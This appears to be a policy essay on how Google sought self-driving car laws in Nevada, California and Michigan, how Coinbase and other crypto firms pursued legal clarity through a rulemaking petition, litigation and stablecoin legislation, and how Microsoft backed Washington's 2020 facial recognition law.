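Google was testing self-driving cars on California's roads before any state had a law about them. It asked Nevada for a law in 2011 and California for one in 2012, and both states passed one. Unlike the drone companies, Google had good reason to start with the states, because they license drivers and register cars. The federal government sets safety standards for building cars, but it had none for automated driving. In 2016 General Motors backed a Michigan bill that would have reserved automated ride services for vehicle manufacturers.

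### How Google got a law in Nevada

Google's campaign to legalize driverless cars began at a Las Vegas electronics show in January 2011, according to the Associated Press's *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (2014). David Goldwater, a former Nevada legislator turned lobbyist, started talking there with Anthony Levandowski, a leader of Google's car project. Google hired Goldwater after he suggested starting in Nevada, where the legislature likes to regulate lightly, instead of risking a political fight in California.

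By then Google had quietly tested its self-driving cars over more than 100,000 miles in California with a safety driver behind the wheel. It expected lawmakers to regulate the technology eventually. A law prompted by a bad accident could delay the technology by years, so Google wanted one passed while its safety record was still clean.

Google's first request was small. In February 2011, Nevada's senators were considering a ban on using handheld phones while driving, and Goldwater asked them on Google's behalf to exempt people in self-driving cars. The *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2011) report him saying that technology was "way ahead of the law" and that the governor's office and the director of the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already supported Google's plans.

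The main request came in April, in bill AB 511. Goldwater wanted the DMV to create a driver's license endorsement for people who operate self-driving cars. The Nevada Assembly's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011) record him saying that Google wanted no money, no new tax breaks and no "carve outs". When a legislator asked whether the technology would be developed in Nevada, he made no promise and said only that businesses tend to go where the law is ahead of the technology.

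Nobody testified against AB 511. The Associated Press says the bill passed too quickly for carmakers to influence it, but that is probably only part of the explanation. The committee had merged Google's proposal with a General Motors plan for electric-car parking, and General Motors' lobbyist presented the parking plan at the same hearing. So at least one big carmaker knew about the bill and didn't object.

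The test rides may also get too much credit for the passage of Nevada's bill. The Associated Press reports that the governor and other policymakers came away from them enthusiastic. But the governor took his ride in July, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, and the bill had passed in June, so his ride could have helped Google only afterward.

AB 511 required the DMV to write operating rules and insurance standards before the cars could be used legally, according to Physics Today's *Self-driving cars get the go-ahead in Nevada* (2011). The DMV's staff had a few months to do this for a technology they didn't know. Their director, Bruce Breslow, shelved other projects to find the $200,000 it would cost. Google sent David Estrada, legal director of its research division, to the drafting meetings in Carson City, and Breslow credited him with making the rules far shorter and less onerous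 than they would have been.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar then at Stanford, told the Associated Press about one session at which Google, rather than the DMV, responded to the auto industry's suggestions. "It wasn't always clear who was leading," he said. The DMV had to learn about the technology from somebody, and in 2011 few people outside Google could have taught it. Short rules also helped any company that came later. But the arrangement gave Google, an applicant itself, unusual influence over the conditions its future competitors would have to meet.

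### Were the cars already legal?

In *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, Smith (2013) found no law that categorically prohibits automated driving. He started from the principle that the law permits whatever it doesn't prohibit, then searched for a prohibition in an international treaty, federal vehicle rules and, as the 2014 law review version sets out, the vehicle codes of all 50 states. The Associated Press, by contrast, wrote that driverless cars had been "almost certainly" illegal in the United States before Google's campaign.

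The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic was one of the more serious obstacles. It requires every vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times, and no state can repeal it because it has the force of federal law. Smith argued that the cars Google was testing satisfied the treaty because a person could start them, stop them or intervene. He thought even an empty car would probably satisfy it if it drove at least as safely and lawfully as a human. That second reading stretches the treaty's wording much further, since it treats good driving as a form of control and lets a computer or a company be the driver.

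Some state rules were also awkward for self-driving cars. New York required drivers to keep one hand on the wheel but did not require them to steer with it. The District of Columbia required a driver's full time and attention. Even people who broke no traffic law could be negligent if their car hit someone while they were reading a newspaper.

California officials agreed with Smith about their state. Cornwell (2012), in *Bill Analysis*, told the state Senate that existing law did not require a person to drive a vehicle. The law that California then passed says the state "presently does not prohibit or specifically regulate" autonomous vehicles. According to Lenth (2013), in *Chapter 570*, a law review article on the statute, Levandowski had explained that Google stayed within the law by always having someone behind the wheel, ready to take over.

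So Google could keep testing without a new law, but it needed, or at least wanted, one for the product it hoped to sell. Supporters of the California bill told Cornwell that investors wanted to be confident the finished car would be legal to drive there. Smith conceded that "definitely legal" sounds very different from "probably legal". He later told a reporter, in an article excerpted by Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*, that legality depends on interpretation or enforcement discretion, and that a state hostile to the technology would likely read the same laws the other way. A company would struggle to plan a national business that depended on how each state read and enforced its laws.

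Google therefore asked for legal certainty more than for permission. Nevada provided that certainty but added a new requirement that both the car and its operator have special registration. Arizona, which had considered and rejected a similar bill, required neither registration. Smith thought Nevada and California had mainly regulated automated cars, although most people thought the states had legalized them.

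### California and the empty driver's seat

In January 2012 Google approached Alex Padilla, a California state senator with an engineering degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He agreed to sponsor a bill, SB 1298, and that March he rode to the press conference in the driver's seat of a Google car. Nevada's law helped him persuade colleagues, who didn't want Google to move jobs there.

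Early versions of the bill were favorable to Google. They would have let a car run with nobody inside once its manufacturer certified that it met a list of requirements, such as a way to switch the system off and an alert if the system failed. Cornwell pointed out that the April draft didn't specify who would receive the certification.

She also found a clause that would have shut out newcomers. It required a company to complete 10,000 miles of road testing with the system switched on before testing in California. Google already had far more than that, but once the bill became law, a new company would have no legal way to drive those miles in the state. The legislature later removed the clause. Nevada put the same requirement into its rules, but it did less damage there because a company could log the miles in another state.

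The harder argument was about cars with no human inside. Howard Posner, who analyzed the bill for the Assembly, thought it was too early to authorize them and advised removing that part of the bill. He wrote in the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Bill Analysis* (2012) that tests with a driver would prepare the public, and that a future legislature would almost certainly approve driverless operation once companies had shown it was safe. He also wanted an independent body to evaluate the test results, since a manufacturer's statement that it had tested its cars did not guarantee that they worked.

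Google opposed the first recommendation. Its representative, Jon Ross, testified that driverless operation was 75 percent of what companies like Google wanted to achieve, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Says California Legislators Could Drive Away Robotic Cars*. Nevada and Florida had left open the possibility of driverless operation, and Ross said that removing it would signal to companies that they should go elsewhere. Posner later told the Associated Press that Padilla had refused to give way, "which in my mind meant Google was not willing to do that." Padilla said his own office had made the decisions.

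The final text, in the California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012), kept the possibility of driverless cars but left the decision to the state's DMV:

- Companies could go on testing with an employee or contractor in the driver's seat, ready to take over.
- To put cars into public use, a manufacturer had to apply to the DMV, which had to approve the application if it was satisfied that the cars were safe.
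- For cars that could run without a driver inside, the DMV could add requirements, including a person in the driver's seat. It also had to notify the legislature, and no approval could take effect until 180 days after the application.

IT World Canada reported that the delay would give legislators time to discuss each application. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill at Google's headquarters in September 2012.

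By then Google had accepted a good deal of regulation. Nothing in the old law had clearly stopped it from selling its cars in California, and now it needed an agency's approval. But it had kept a legal way to introduce driverless cars.

### Who answers for a crash

Ordinary traffic law assumes that a person is driving and is the first one to blame. States have differed on who counts as the driver of an automated car. California's 2012 law defined the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever switched the system on. Nevada's first regulations treated the operator as the driver under traffic law, even if that person wasn't in the car.

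This rule works well enough for an owner who sends a car to find a parking space, but badly for a taxi, because a passenger who pressed the start button would be responsible if the car ran a red light. It also makes enforcement difficult. Cornwell noted that the operator could be in another state when the car crashes, and that it was unclear whether the police could issue a ticket. Nevada has since changed the rule for fully autonomous cars. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *"Driver" defined*, a person who switches the system on is not the driver unless that person owns the car.

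Google's early test cars were mostly Toyota Priuses that it had fitted with its own sensors and software. If one of them hit a pedestrian because the software failed to detect her, she could sue Google, but she could also sue Toyota, since Toyota built the car and has plenty of money. Toyota might win, but it would have to pay lawyers to prove that the fault lay in equipment it hadn't installed and perhaps didn't know about.

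The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, whose members included Ford, Chrysler and Toyota, opposed SB 1298 on these grounds. "Who's going to get sued? We are," its lobbyist, Gene Erbin, told a Senate committee (McGreevy, 2012, *Automakers put speed bump in front of bill on driverless cars*). Padilla maintained that existing law already protected carmakers in such cases, but the carmakers wanted the bill to say so. Here, too, an industry whose legal position was probably sound asked for certainty, though this time Google's ally thought it unnecessary.

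The dispute delayed a committee vote by a week, and Padilla promised to work on the wording over the summer. Trial lawyers, who represent injured people, lobbied against protection for carmakers and won. They had an obvious interest but also a reasonable argument. An injured person often can't tell at first whether the brakes or the software failed, and a rule that removes one defendant in advance makes it easier for each company to blame the other. Consumer Watchdog's *Drive Toward Autonomous Cars Shouldn't Be So Automatic, Critics Warn* reports that after the signing, the Alliance complained that the law did not protect a carmaker whose vehicle somebody had converted without its consent.

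Nevada gave carmakers the liability protection that California had refused them. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Manufacturer not liable for certain damages* (2015), a provision dating from 2013, shields the original manufacturer from liability for defects caused by a third party's conversion of the car, but not from liability for defects already present when the car left the factory. In the Prius example, Toyota would be protected if the software failed, but not if it had sold the car with bad brakes. This protection is narrower than the nuclear industry's, which covered a reactor's suppliers even when their own parts were at fault.

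Insurance was the simplest of the three questions. California required companies to show that they could pay $5 million, through insurance, a bond or their own funds, first for testing and again for public use. This was a minimum, so a court could still order Google to pay $50 million, whereas the nuclear law of 1957 capped what victims could collect. A flat requirement is harder on a startup than on Google, though a startup would pay an annual premium, not the full $5 million.

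For ride services, a law can hold the company that runs the service liable, so that a passenger doesn't have to work out whose software was running. Nevada now does this for one category of provider. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Liability in tort of monitored autonomous vehicle providers* (2026) makes the provider liable for damages arising from the rides.

### The power California used against Google

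The DMV was supposed to finish its rules for public use by January 1, 2015, but it didn't publish a draft until December of that year. The draft would have required every car to have a licensed driver, a steering wheel and pedals. Google, which had been building a small prototype without a steering wheel or pedals, said it was gravely disappointed.

*Google Enlisted Obama Officials to Lobby States on Driverless Cars*, by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of Google, traces the requirement for a licensed driver to the 2012 law, SB 1298. But outside of testing, the law only allowed the DMV to require one. Google had fought for the bill, which let the DMV approve driverless cars, but the same clause also let the agency refuse them. Without SB 1298, the DMV would not have had that specific power.

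Google argued that a human who might intervene would make the car less safe. The argument served Google's interests, but it was plausible. People pay less attention when they have nothing to do, and Lenth quotes an engineering expert who warned that an untrained driver may have no time to react to an alarm. The DMV's position was also reasonable, because nobody had yet shown that a car could do without a human backup.

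Google also approached the federal auto safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The Tech Transparency Project counted at least two dozen meetings between them from 2011 to 2016. NHTSA's deputy head, Ron Medford, left to join Google's car project. In February 2016 the agency largely accepted Google's view that software could count as the "driver" under federal vehicle standards. The meetings are better evidence of Google's access to the agency than of a flaw in its argument, and the ruling didn't overturn California's power over its own roads.

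California eventually dropped the requirement. Rules that took effect in 2018 let companies apply to test cars with nobody inside and then to offer them to the public. Google had waited about six years after SB 1298 for this change, which it had said was three quarters of what it wanted.

### Michigan and the definition of a manufacturer

Michigan passed a law in 2013 that allowed companies to test automated cars with a driver but otherwise prohibited people from using them in automated mode. Carmakers in Detroit therefore faced a ban, which Google had not faced in Nevada.

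A package of bills in 2016 removed the ban and allowed cars with no human operator. One of the bills, the Safe Autonomous Vehicle (SAVE) Act, set terms for on-demand fleets, in which passengers summon a driverless car by phone. The original version allowed only a "motor vehicle manufacturer" to run such a fleet. General Motors supported the bill. The company had bought Cruise, a self-driving startup, that spring and had invested $500 million in the ride service Lyft.

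Google, Uber and Lyft objected. Google developed driving systems and put them into other companies' cars, so it might not have counted as a manufacturer. Uber and Lyft ran the country's two largest ride services but didn't make vehicles. Under the original wording, they would have needed a carmaker's cooperation to offer driverless rides in Michigan, and some carmakers wanted to run their own ride services. Lyft objected even though General Motors was one of its biggest investors.

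The legislature compromised by widening the definition. A technology company could also qualify if it had made automated vehicles that met federal safety standards, had driven at least one million miles on public roads with the system on and a test driver in the car, and had $10 million of insurance. Governor Rick Snyder signed the package in December 2016.

Michigan's threshold of a million miles is 100 times Nevada's 10,000. A company with ten test cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would meet Nevada's requirement in ten days and Michigan's in about two years and nine months. Google had already driven more than a million miles, so the compromise accommodated the most powerful objector but did much less for a startup. An established carmaker needed no test miles to count as a manufacturer, even if it had barely begun work on automated driving.

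General Motors then promoted similar bills in other states, including Illinois, Maryland, Tennessee and Georgia. It defended them on safety grounds, arguing that a company that builds the whole vehicle knows how the software, brakes and steering work together and has experience with federal standards and recalls. The argument has some merit, and California's dispute over converted cars shows why a carmaker would worry about others modifying its products.

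But a state can get the same accountability without reserving the business for carmakers. California's 2012 law treats whoever installs the automated system as its manufacturer, with the same duties to certify, insure and apply for approval as a company that builds the entire car. The only safety benefit General Motors' version may have had over this approach is experience with recalls, and a state could have required that directly. Google's competitors and partners made a similar argument in 2017, and Georgia passed a law that year without the restriction.

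### The patchwork now, and the bills in Congress

Only a handful of states had laws on automated cars in 2015, and at least 15 more were considering them, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada is riding shotgun in self-driving car industry*. Well over half of states now have them, and some later laws are looser than the first ones. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) revised the state's law to authorize licensed companies to carry passengers in fully autonomous vehicles. A witness told the Nevada Senate Committee on Transportation (2017) that the state was scaling back the regulatory authority it had pioneered in 2011.

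Google's project, now a separate company, Waymo, carries paying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, among other cities. Amazon's Zoox opened its Las Vegas service to the public in 2025, using a vehicle with no steering wheel.

The kind of accident Google had feared happened to other companies. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the governor suspended Uber's testing. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In both cases officials acted mainly against the company involved and let its competitors continue. This suggests Google overestimated the danger of a general backlash, although both states had by then spent years getting used to the technology.

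Companies that once sought laws state by state now want Congress to set one rule. Some federal safety standards are still written for cars with human controls, and NHTSA can exempt only 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised that limit to as many as 100,000 and preempted state rules on the design and performance of automated driving systems. A companion bill stalled in the Senate, partly over safety and whether injured passengers could sue or would have to accept private arbitration.

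Newer bills contain similar proposals. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, introduced in 2025, would set a federal framework for driverless trucks and override state laws that hinder them. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require a developer to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that its system is safe enough. It would also raise the exemption limit and preempt state rules on how the systems perform. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo, backs such federal legislation. Safety advocates, trial lawyers and the Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, have opposed broad preemption.

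How much the public would lose from preemption depends on what replaces the state rules. Federal vehicle standards already override conflicting state ones, as Cornwell noted in 2012, but at the time NHTSA hadn't written a standard for automated driving. If Congress displaces state performance rules before a federal standard exists, companies get immediate relief from the patchwork while the public waits for a replacement. A required safety case would fill some of that gap, provided someone outside the company has the expertise and authority to reject a bad one.

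### Nevada and Michigan on the six tests

Michigan's carmakers had a stronger case than Google that the law stood in their way, because the state's 2013 law banned exactly what they wanted to do. In Nevada, Google faced only doubt about the law and the possibility of a worse law later. If this were the only test, General Motors would look like the company asking for a rule that opens the market.

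The impression reverses when we look at who could enter the market. Nevada's rules were open to any applicant with 10,000 miles of testing, a safety plan and a plan for training test drivers, as Scientific American's *Google Is My Pilot* describes. They made entry a little harder than in Arizona, which had no special rules. Michigan's package made entry easier than it had been under the ban, but it helped carmakers far more than anyone else. The original bill would have kept technology companies from running their own fleets.

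Challengers' positions and the costs of compliance support the same conclusion. No one opposed AB 511 at its Assembly hearing, although that is weak evidence because hardly anyone else had a car to test. In Michigan, three of the companies most likely to compete with General Motors' ride service objected to the same clause. Google had to pay for permits and training, as did later applicants, while General Motors could meet the SAVE Act's main condition at no cost because it had been a manufacturer for a century.

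Both companies supported binding laws, but Google had helped write Nevada's, while General Motors kept promoting Michigan's original restriction elsewhere after the legislature had softened it. General Motors' choice is more revealing, because a company that only wanted to end a ban could have promoted the compromise.

By late 2015, Nevada had licensed four more companies and was considering two further applications, the Las Vegas Sun reported. The head of the state's testing program said regulation had drawn the truck maker Daimler to Nevada. Smith said it wasn't clear that passing a law had led to more testing anywhere. Texas and Arizona attracted companies by relying on existing law. Nevada's law may have mattered most as an example that Google could show to California.

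General Motors wanted Michigan's clause, but the clause didn't secure the market for the company. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Waymo, which uses vehicles that other companies build, became the largest driverless ride service in the country.

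## Cryptocurrency firms' campaign for legal clarity

Google could keep testing its cars while lawmakers wrote rules, because no regulator was trying to stop it. American cryptocurrency exchanges also worked under laws that didn't clearly forbid their business, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued several of them. Coinbase, the largest, asked the SEC for rules in July 2022 and went to court when it got none. In 2025 the industry won a federal law on stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. It has had less success with a broader bill on trading other tokens.

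### Security, commodity or neither

A digital token is an entry on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep copies of. If the token is a security, like a share or a bond, the SEC regulates it. The issuer normally has to register it and publish information for investors, and any exchange that lists it has to register too. If the token is a commodity, like gold, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is responsible for it. The CFTC regulates futures closely but has little power over trade in the commodity itself, beyond pursuing fraud and manipulation. An exchange that hasn't registered with the SEC could therefore be operating illegally if a token it lists is a security, but be only lightly regulated if its tokens are commodities.

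Under the main test, which the Supreme Court set in 1946 in a case about Florida orange groves, a deal is an "investment contract", and so a security, if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect to profit from someone else's efforts. Judge Ambro (2025), in *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, describes the DAO as an easy case. Its buyers received tokens with voting rights and a share of future earnings, and the SEC declared those tokens securities in 2017.

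Judge Stephanos Bibas, who joined Ambro's opinion and added one of his own, gave a harder example. Filecoin holders can use their tokens to rent storage space on other people's hard drives, but some presumably bought the tokens hoping the price would rise. Bibas thought a token might be a security while its promoters were building the network and stop being one once the network ran without them. An exchange that listed such a token would have to know when that change happened.

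### Regulation by lawsuit

The SEC's staff published a list of relevant factors in 2019, but the agency mostly communicated its views through lawsuits. Its first crypto cases involved ordinary frauds. After 2017 it pursued tokens that resembled stock and a few that had practical uses, while thousands of other token sales went unchallenged. In 2022 prices crashed, and the exchange FTX collapsed and turned out to be a fraud. The SEC then went after the trading platforms.

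In June 2023 the SEC sued Binance and Coinbase one day apart. Judge Bibas noticed that the Coinbase complaint named as securities six tokens that Binance also listed but that were missing from the Binance complaint. Three tokens named in the Binance complaint were likewise listed on Coinbase but missing from the Coinbase complaint. The SEC described both lists as incomplete, so they didn't strictly contradict each other, but another exchange couldn't have learned from them which tokens to drop.

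Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC, thought the law was clear enough and told platforms to "come in and register". But according to Bibas, the brokers eToro and Cumberland registered, then learned they could deal only in Bitcoin and Ether. Coinbase complained that a registered securities exchange could list only registered securities, which would rule out most of what it sold. It also read the capital rules as requiring a dollar of its own cash for every dollar of token securities it held for customers.

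Some of the confusion was probably convenient for the firms, since an exchange that says it doesn't know whether its tokens are securities may suspect that they are.

### Coinbase goes to court

Coinbase's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022) asked the SEC to say which tokens were securities and to write workable rules for trading them. It complained that the classification was unclear, that some requirements couldn't work on a blockchain, and that others were too burdensome. Coinbase said it would consider trading token securities through its registered subsidiaries once suitable rules existed.

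The SEC didn't reply for nine months, so Coinbase asked the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit to order a reply. In December 2023 the SEC rejected the petition in a single paragraph. It said it disagreed that existing law was unworkable, had other priorities, and wanted to learn from work already under way. Gensler added that current law "appropriately governs crypto asset securities", as Blockworks reported. Coinbase then asked the court to order the SEC to start writing rules.

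In January 2025 the court gave Coinbase part of what it wanted. Judge Ambro called the SEC's explanation for denying the company's petition "conclusory" and told the agency to provide a better one. But he refused to order new rules, because agencies may usually choose between writing rules and bringing cases, and a company that thinks it had no fair warning can raise that in its own defense. He contrasted Coinbase's mainly economic interests with a case where delay did justify such an order, in which a workplace safety agency had spent almost ten years without finishing a rule on a carcinogen.

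The election helped Coinbase more than the judgment did. Coinbase, the crypto company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were the main funders of Fairshake, a political committee that, with its affiliates, spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional races. AI companies later copied this method. President Trump took office a week after the ruling. The SEC's new leadership set up a task force to write a framework for crypto (SEC, 2025) and dropped the case against Coinbase that February.

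In March 2026 the SEC and CFTC issued a joint interpretation that sorts tokens into five categories, only one of which is inherently a security, according to Orrick's *SEC Issues Interpretive Guidance on Crypto Asset Classification* (2026). A token in another category can still become part of an investment contract, but ThinkAdvisor's *SEC, CFTC Move to Define Which Digital Assets Are Securities* (2026) explains that it can stop being part of one once the issuer has kept or broken its promises. The interpretation answers much of the 2022 petition, but Jenner & Block's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* points out that the agencies could change it under a future administration, which is why companies still want a statute.

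### Why the lawsuit tells us more than the op-ed

On the day Coinbase filed its petition, its policy chief also argued for rules in Fortune. In *Coinbase says the SEC’s lack of clear digital securities rules*, Shirzad (2022) called their absence a "huge missed opportunity". A company loses nothing by publishing such an article if the rules are never written.

The lawsuit was riskier because Coinbase was asking a court to make Gensler's SEC write the rules, and Gensler had already said that most tokens were securities. Coinbase couldn't have controlled the text, and strict rules would have removed its best excuse for not complying. A company that profited from vagueness, or only wanted to look responsible, would have had little reason to take that risk. The suit is also hard to explain as an attempt to burden smaller exchanges, since there were easier ways to do that than relying on a hostile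 regulator.

Coinbase may have acted partly in self-defense. Blockworks notes that the company first went to court after it received a Wells notice, the SEC's warning that its staff may recommend charges. An unanswered petition is useful to a defendant who plans to argue that the rules were unclear. Coinbase filed the petition about eight months before the notice, so self-defense can't explain everything. But on the day it filed, the SEC accused a former Coinbase manager of insider trading in tokens that the agency called securities. I think the suit is fairly strong evidence that Coinbase wanted an answer, but weak evidence that it would have accepted strict rules.

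### The GENIUS Act

Stablecoin issuers had less trouble with the law. They could already sell stablecoins without a new statute, and people held about $260 billion of them by July 2025, though the SEC had investigated one issuer, Paxos, in 2023. Their bigger problem was trust, because a stablecoin is worth a dollar only if its issuer can pay a dollar. Holders can't easily inspect the reserves, much as Akerlof's used-car buyers couldn't easily judge a car's quality. TerraUSD, which relied on an algorithm instead of cash reserves, collapsed in 2022. USDC, issued by the American company Circle, fell below 90 cents in March 2023 because $3.3 billion of its reserves were in Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed.

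President Trump signed the GENIUS Act on July 18, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026) sets out the main terms. An issuer must hold at least a dollar of reserves for every dollar of stablecoins, in cash, bank deposits, short-dated Treasury bills and similar assets. If an issuer goes bankrupt, holders get paid before its other creditors. Issuers don't have to meet the capital standards that apply to banks, but regulators must write separate capital rules for them. Bank deposits remain a permitted reserve, so the Act wouldn't by itself have prevented USDC's fall below a dollar in March 2023.

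Issuers must publish what is in their reserves every month. An accounting firm examines the figures, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify them, with criminal penalties for false certification, according to Katten's *Payment Stablecoins Get Smart or GENIUS Like*. Issuers with more than $50 billion outstanding also need audited annual accounts. Only Circle and its larger competitor Tether were that big when the Act passed.

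Banks can issue stablecoins through subsidiaries, and other companies can apply for a license. If the federal regulator doesn't act on an application within 120 days, the applicant is approved automatically. Nonbank issuers with less than $10 billion outstanding can choose a state regulator instead if the state's rules are substantially similar to the federal ones. A publicly traded company outside finance, such as a large retailer, needs the unanimous consent of a committee of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer. Foreign issuers can sell to Americans only if they meet certain conditions, including being subject to comparable regulation at home. From July 2028, exchanges generally can't offer Americans stablecoins from issuers that don't meet these requirements, as Paul, Weiss' *GENIUS Act Ushers in Comprehensive Federal Regulation of Payment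 Stablecoins* explains.

It is too early to credit the Act with much. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*, its main framework was still waiting for final rules in 2026 and takes effect no later than January 18, 2027. Total stablecoin supply was about $160 billion in mid-2024, $260 billion when the Act passed and $310 billion at the start of 2026. It grew by $8 billion to $9 billion a month both before and after passage, so the Act made no obvious difference to the trend in its first half year.

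Some firms have entered the market. In December 2025 a federal bank regulator conditionally approved trust bank charters for five crypto firms, though three of them, Circle, Ripple and Paxos, already issued stablecoins. Tether launched a separate coin for the American market in January 2026. At that point Tether had roughly 60 percent of the world market and Circle about a quarter, much the same as when the Act passed.

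### New York's BitLicense

New York had tried licensing ten years earlier, with discouraging results. In June 2015, its financial regulator finished the BitLicense, a license for companies that stored, exchanged or transmitted virtual currency for New Yorkers. The application fee was $5,000, but applicants also needed a compliance officer, a cybersecurity program, enough capital to satisfy the regulator, and written approval before they introduced a materially new product. The exchange Bitstamp estimated that applying cost it about $100,000, including lawyers and staff time. That is 0.5 percent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $20 million, and 50 percent for one that takes in $200,000.

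At least ten companies stopped serving New York, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex. Circle received the state's first cryptocurrency license in September 2015, and Coinbase received the third in January 2017. By the end of 2017, the state had granted four licenses and had given trust charters to two other companies. In 2020 it created a conditional license for newcomers, which required them to work with an already licensed company. PayPal, already a large company, received the first conditional license.

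The companies that left New York knew exactly what the state required and would have preferred the earlier uncertainty. The BitLicense wasn't mainly the industry's idea, so it is weak evidence of what companies wanted, but it shows that "clarity" can mean a rule that only a few companies can afford. The GENIUS Act avoids some of this problem with its deadline for regulators, its state option and an audit requirement that depends on size.

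New Yorkers did get something for the inconvenience. FTX never obtained a BitLicense, and its American exchange didn't accept customers from the state.

### The bill that stalled

The CLARITY Act would write into law how the SEC and the CFTC divide oversight of cryptocurrency. The House passed it 294 to 134 in July 2025. In January 2026, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, withdrew the company's support the day before a Senate committee was due to vote on its own version of the bill. He said he would rather have no bill than a bad one. The committee postponed the vote.

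Armstrong objected to limits on tokenized shares and on decentralized finance (trading and lending through software with no company in the middle), to a shift of power from the CFTC to the SEC, and to proposals that would end rewards on stablecoins. If a customer holds $1,000 of stablecoins and the issuer keeps the reserves in Treasury bills at 4 percent, the issuer earns $40 a year. The GENIUS Act bars issuers from paying interest to holders, but it doesn't stop an exchange from paying its customers. Coinbase gets a share of the income from USDC's reserves and pays rewards to people who hold the coin. Banks want the ban extended to exchanges because they fear losing deposits.

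Some of Coinbase's objections were about what would be legal, and one was about protecting a good source of income. Kraken, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz kept supporting the bill, which suggests that companies with less at stake in stablecoin rewards could accept its text. Coinbase could also be more selective than in 2023, when the SEC was suing it and almost any workable statute would have helped. By 2026 the suit had ended and friendlier regulators were in charge.

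Supporters of the CLARITY Act hoped to have it signed by July 4, but disputes over ethics rules, decentralized finance and stablecoin rewards kept it short of the 60 votes it needed, according to *CLARITY Act Stalls* (Mathew, 2026). On September 15 the Senate refused to take it up, by 49 votes to 50, according to *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (EconoTimes, 2026). It still hadn't passed in mid-November, when Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, asked whether it could pass before January. If it doesn't, supporters will have to start again with a new bill.

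### Did the industry want clear rules or easy ones?

Critics say that the law was always fairly clear and that the industry simply disliked it. The SEC's lawyers told the Third Circuit that the agency had no duty to replace the whole framework "simply to make compliance easier for a small set of market participants". Coinbase's own petition partly supports the critics, because in it the company objected to requirements that it admitted were technically possible to meet. Critics also worry that federal approval makes a risky product look safe. The GENIUS Act forbids names that imply a government guarantee, but customers who hear that the federal government licenses stablecoins may wrongly assume that it also insures them.

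The industry replies that the old rules require the wrong things. A token may have no board of directors to describe, but its buyers want to know who can change the code and how easily someone could attack the network. Coinbase proposed that issuers disclose this information. It also argued that blockchains settle trades immediately, so customers don't need a separate broker, exchange and clearinghouse to protect them while they wait for their money.

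I find the reply convincing on disclosure but much less so on intermediaries. Bibas, who was otherwise sympathetic, observed that Coinbase mostly records trades on its own central ledger, not on a blockchain. Its customers therefore have to trust it much as they would an ordinary broker. Keeping those roles separate also protects customers from conflicts of interest. FTX's customers, for example, lost their money after it passed their deposits to a trading firm with the same owner.

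### Coinbase, Circle and the six tests

Coinbase's petition does well on most of the tests. The SEC showed that the obstacle was real when it sued Coinbase, and general rules would have helped any exchange that wanted to enter the market. Support also came from well beyond Coinbase, the market leader. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) urged the SEC to write rules, and the Crypto Council for Innovation, a trade group, backed Coinbase in court. The petition does less well on whether the company would accept costly duties, because Coinbase offered to disclose more about tokens but mostly wanted to drop requirements that cost it money.

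The GENIUS Act is harder to classify. Almost anyone could issue a stablecoin before, so the license makes entry harder for a small startup, but the Act makes entry possible for a bank whose lawyers wouldn't let it deal in stablecoins. Circle supported the law and already published monthly reserve reports checked by an accounting firm. Its main competitor, Tether, based in El Salvador, held gold and Bitcoin among its reserves, which the Act doesn't allow. Circle therefore had much less to change in order to comply. But the Act's requirements are also roughly what anyone would choose to make sure that a dollar token is worth a dollar, and Tether's decision to launch a compliant coin suggests that it could meet them too.

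## AI companies before state and European lawmakers, 2020 to 2026

Coinbase asked for rules while a federal agency was suing it, but AI developers have mostly been free to sell what they build, so it is harder to find a legal obstacle behind their requests. The closest parallel is facial recognition. ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft* reports that by early 2020 at least seven American cities had blocked government use of the technology over fears about privacy and bias. Microsoft, which sold it, lobbied for a law in Washington, its home state, that would let agencies use it under conditions.

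### Microsoft and Washington's facial recognition law

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020) passed the state Senate by 27 votes to 21, and Governor Jay Inslee signed it that March. Its lead sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft, and *Input* described the law as written by a Microsoft employee.

Washington's facial recognition law places most of its duties on state and local agencies. An agency must announce that it intends to use facial recognition and publish an accountability report. If the system helps decide something important about a person, such as housing, a job or a criminal case, the agency must first test it under working conditions and then have a human review the result. The Washington Times (2020) reported that police need a warrant for many uses. Vendors must let outsiders test the system's accuracy for different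 groups of people. If the tests reveal unfair differences, the vendor has 90 days to reduce them, according to the Security Industry Association's *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* (2020).

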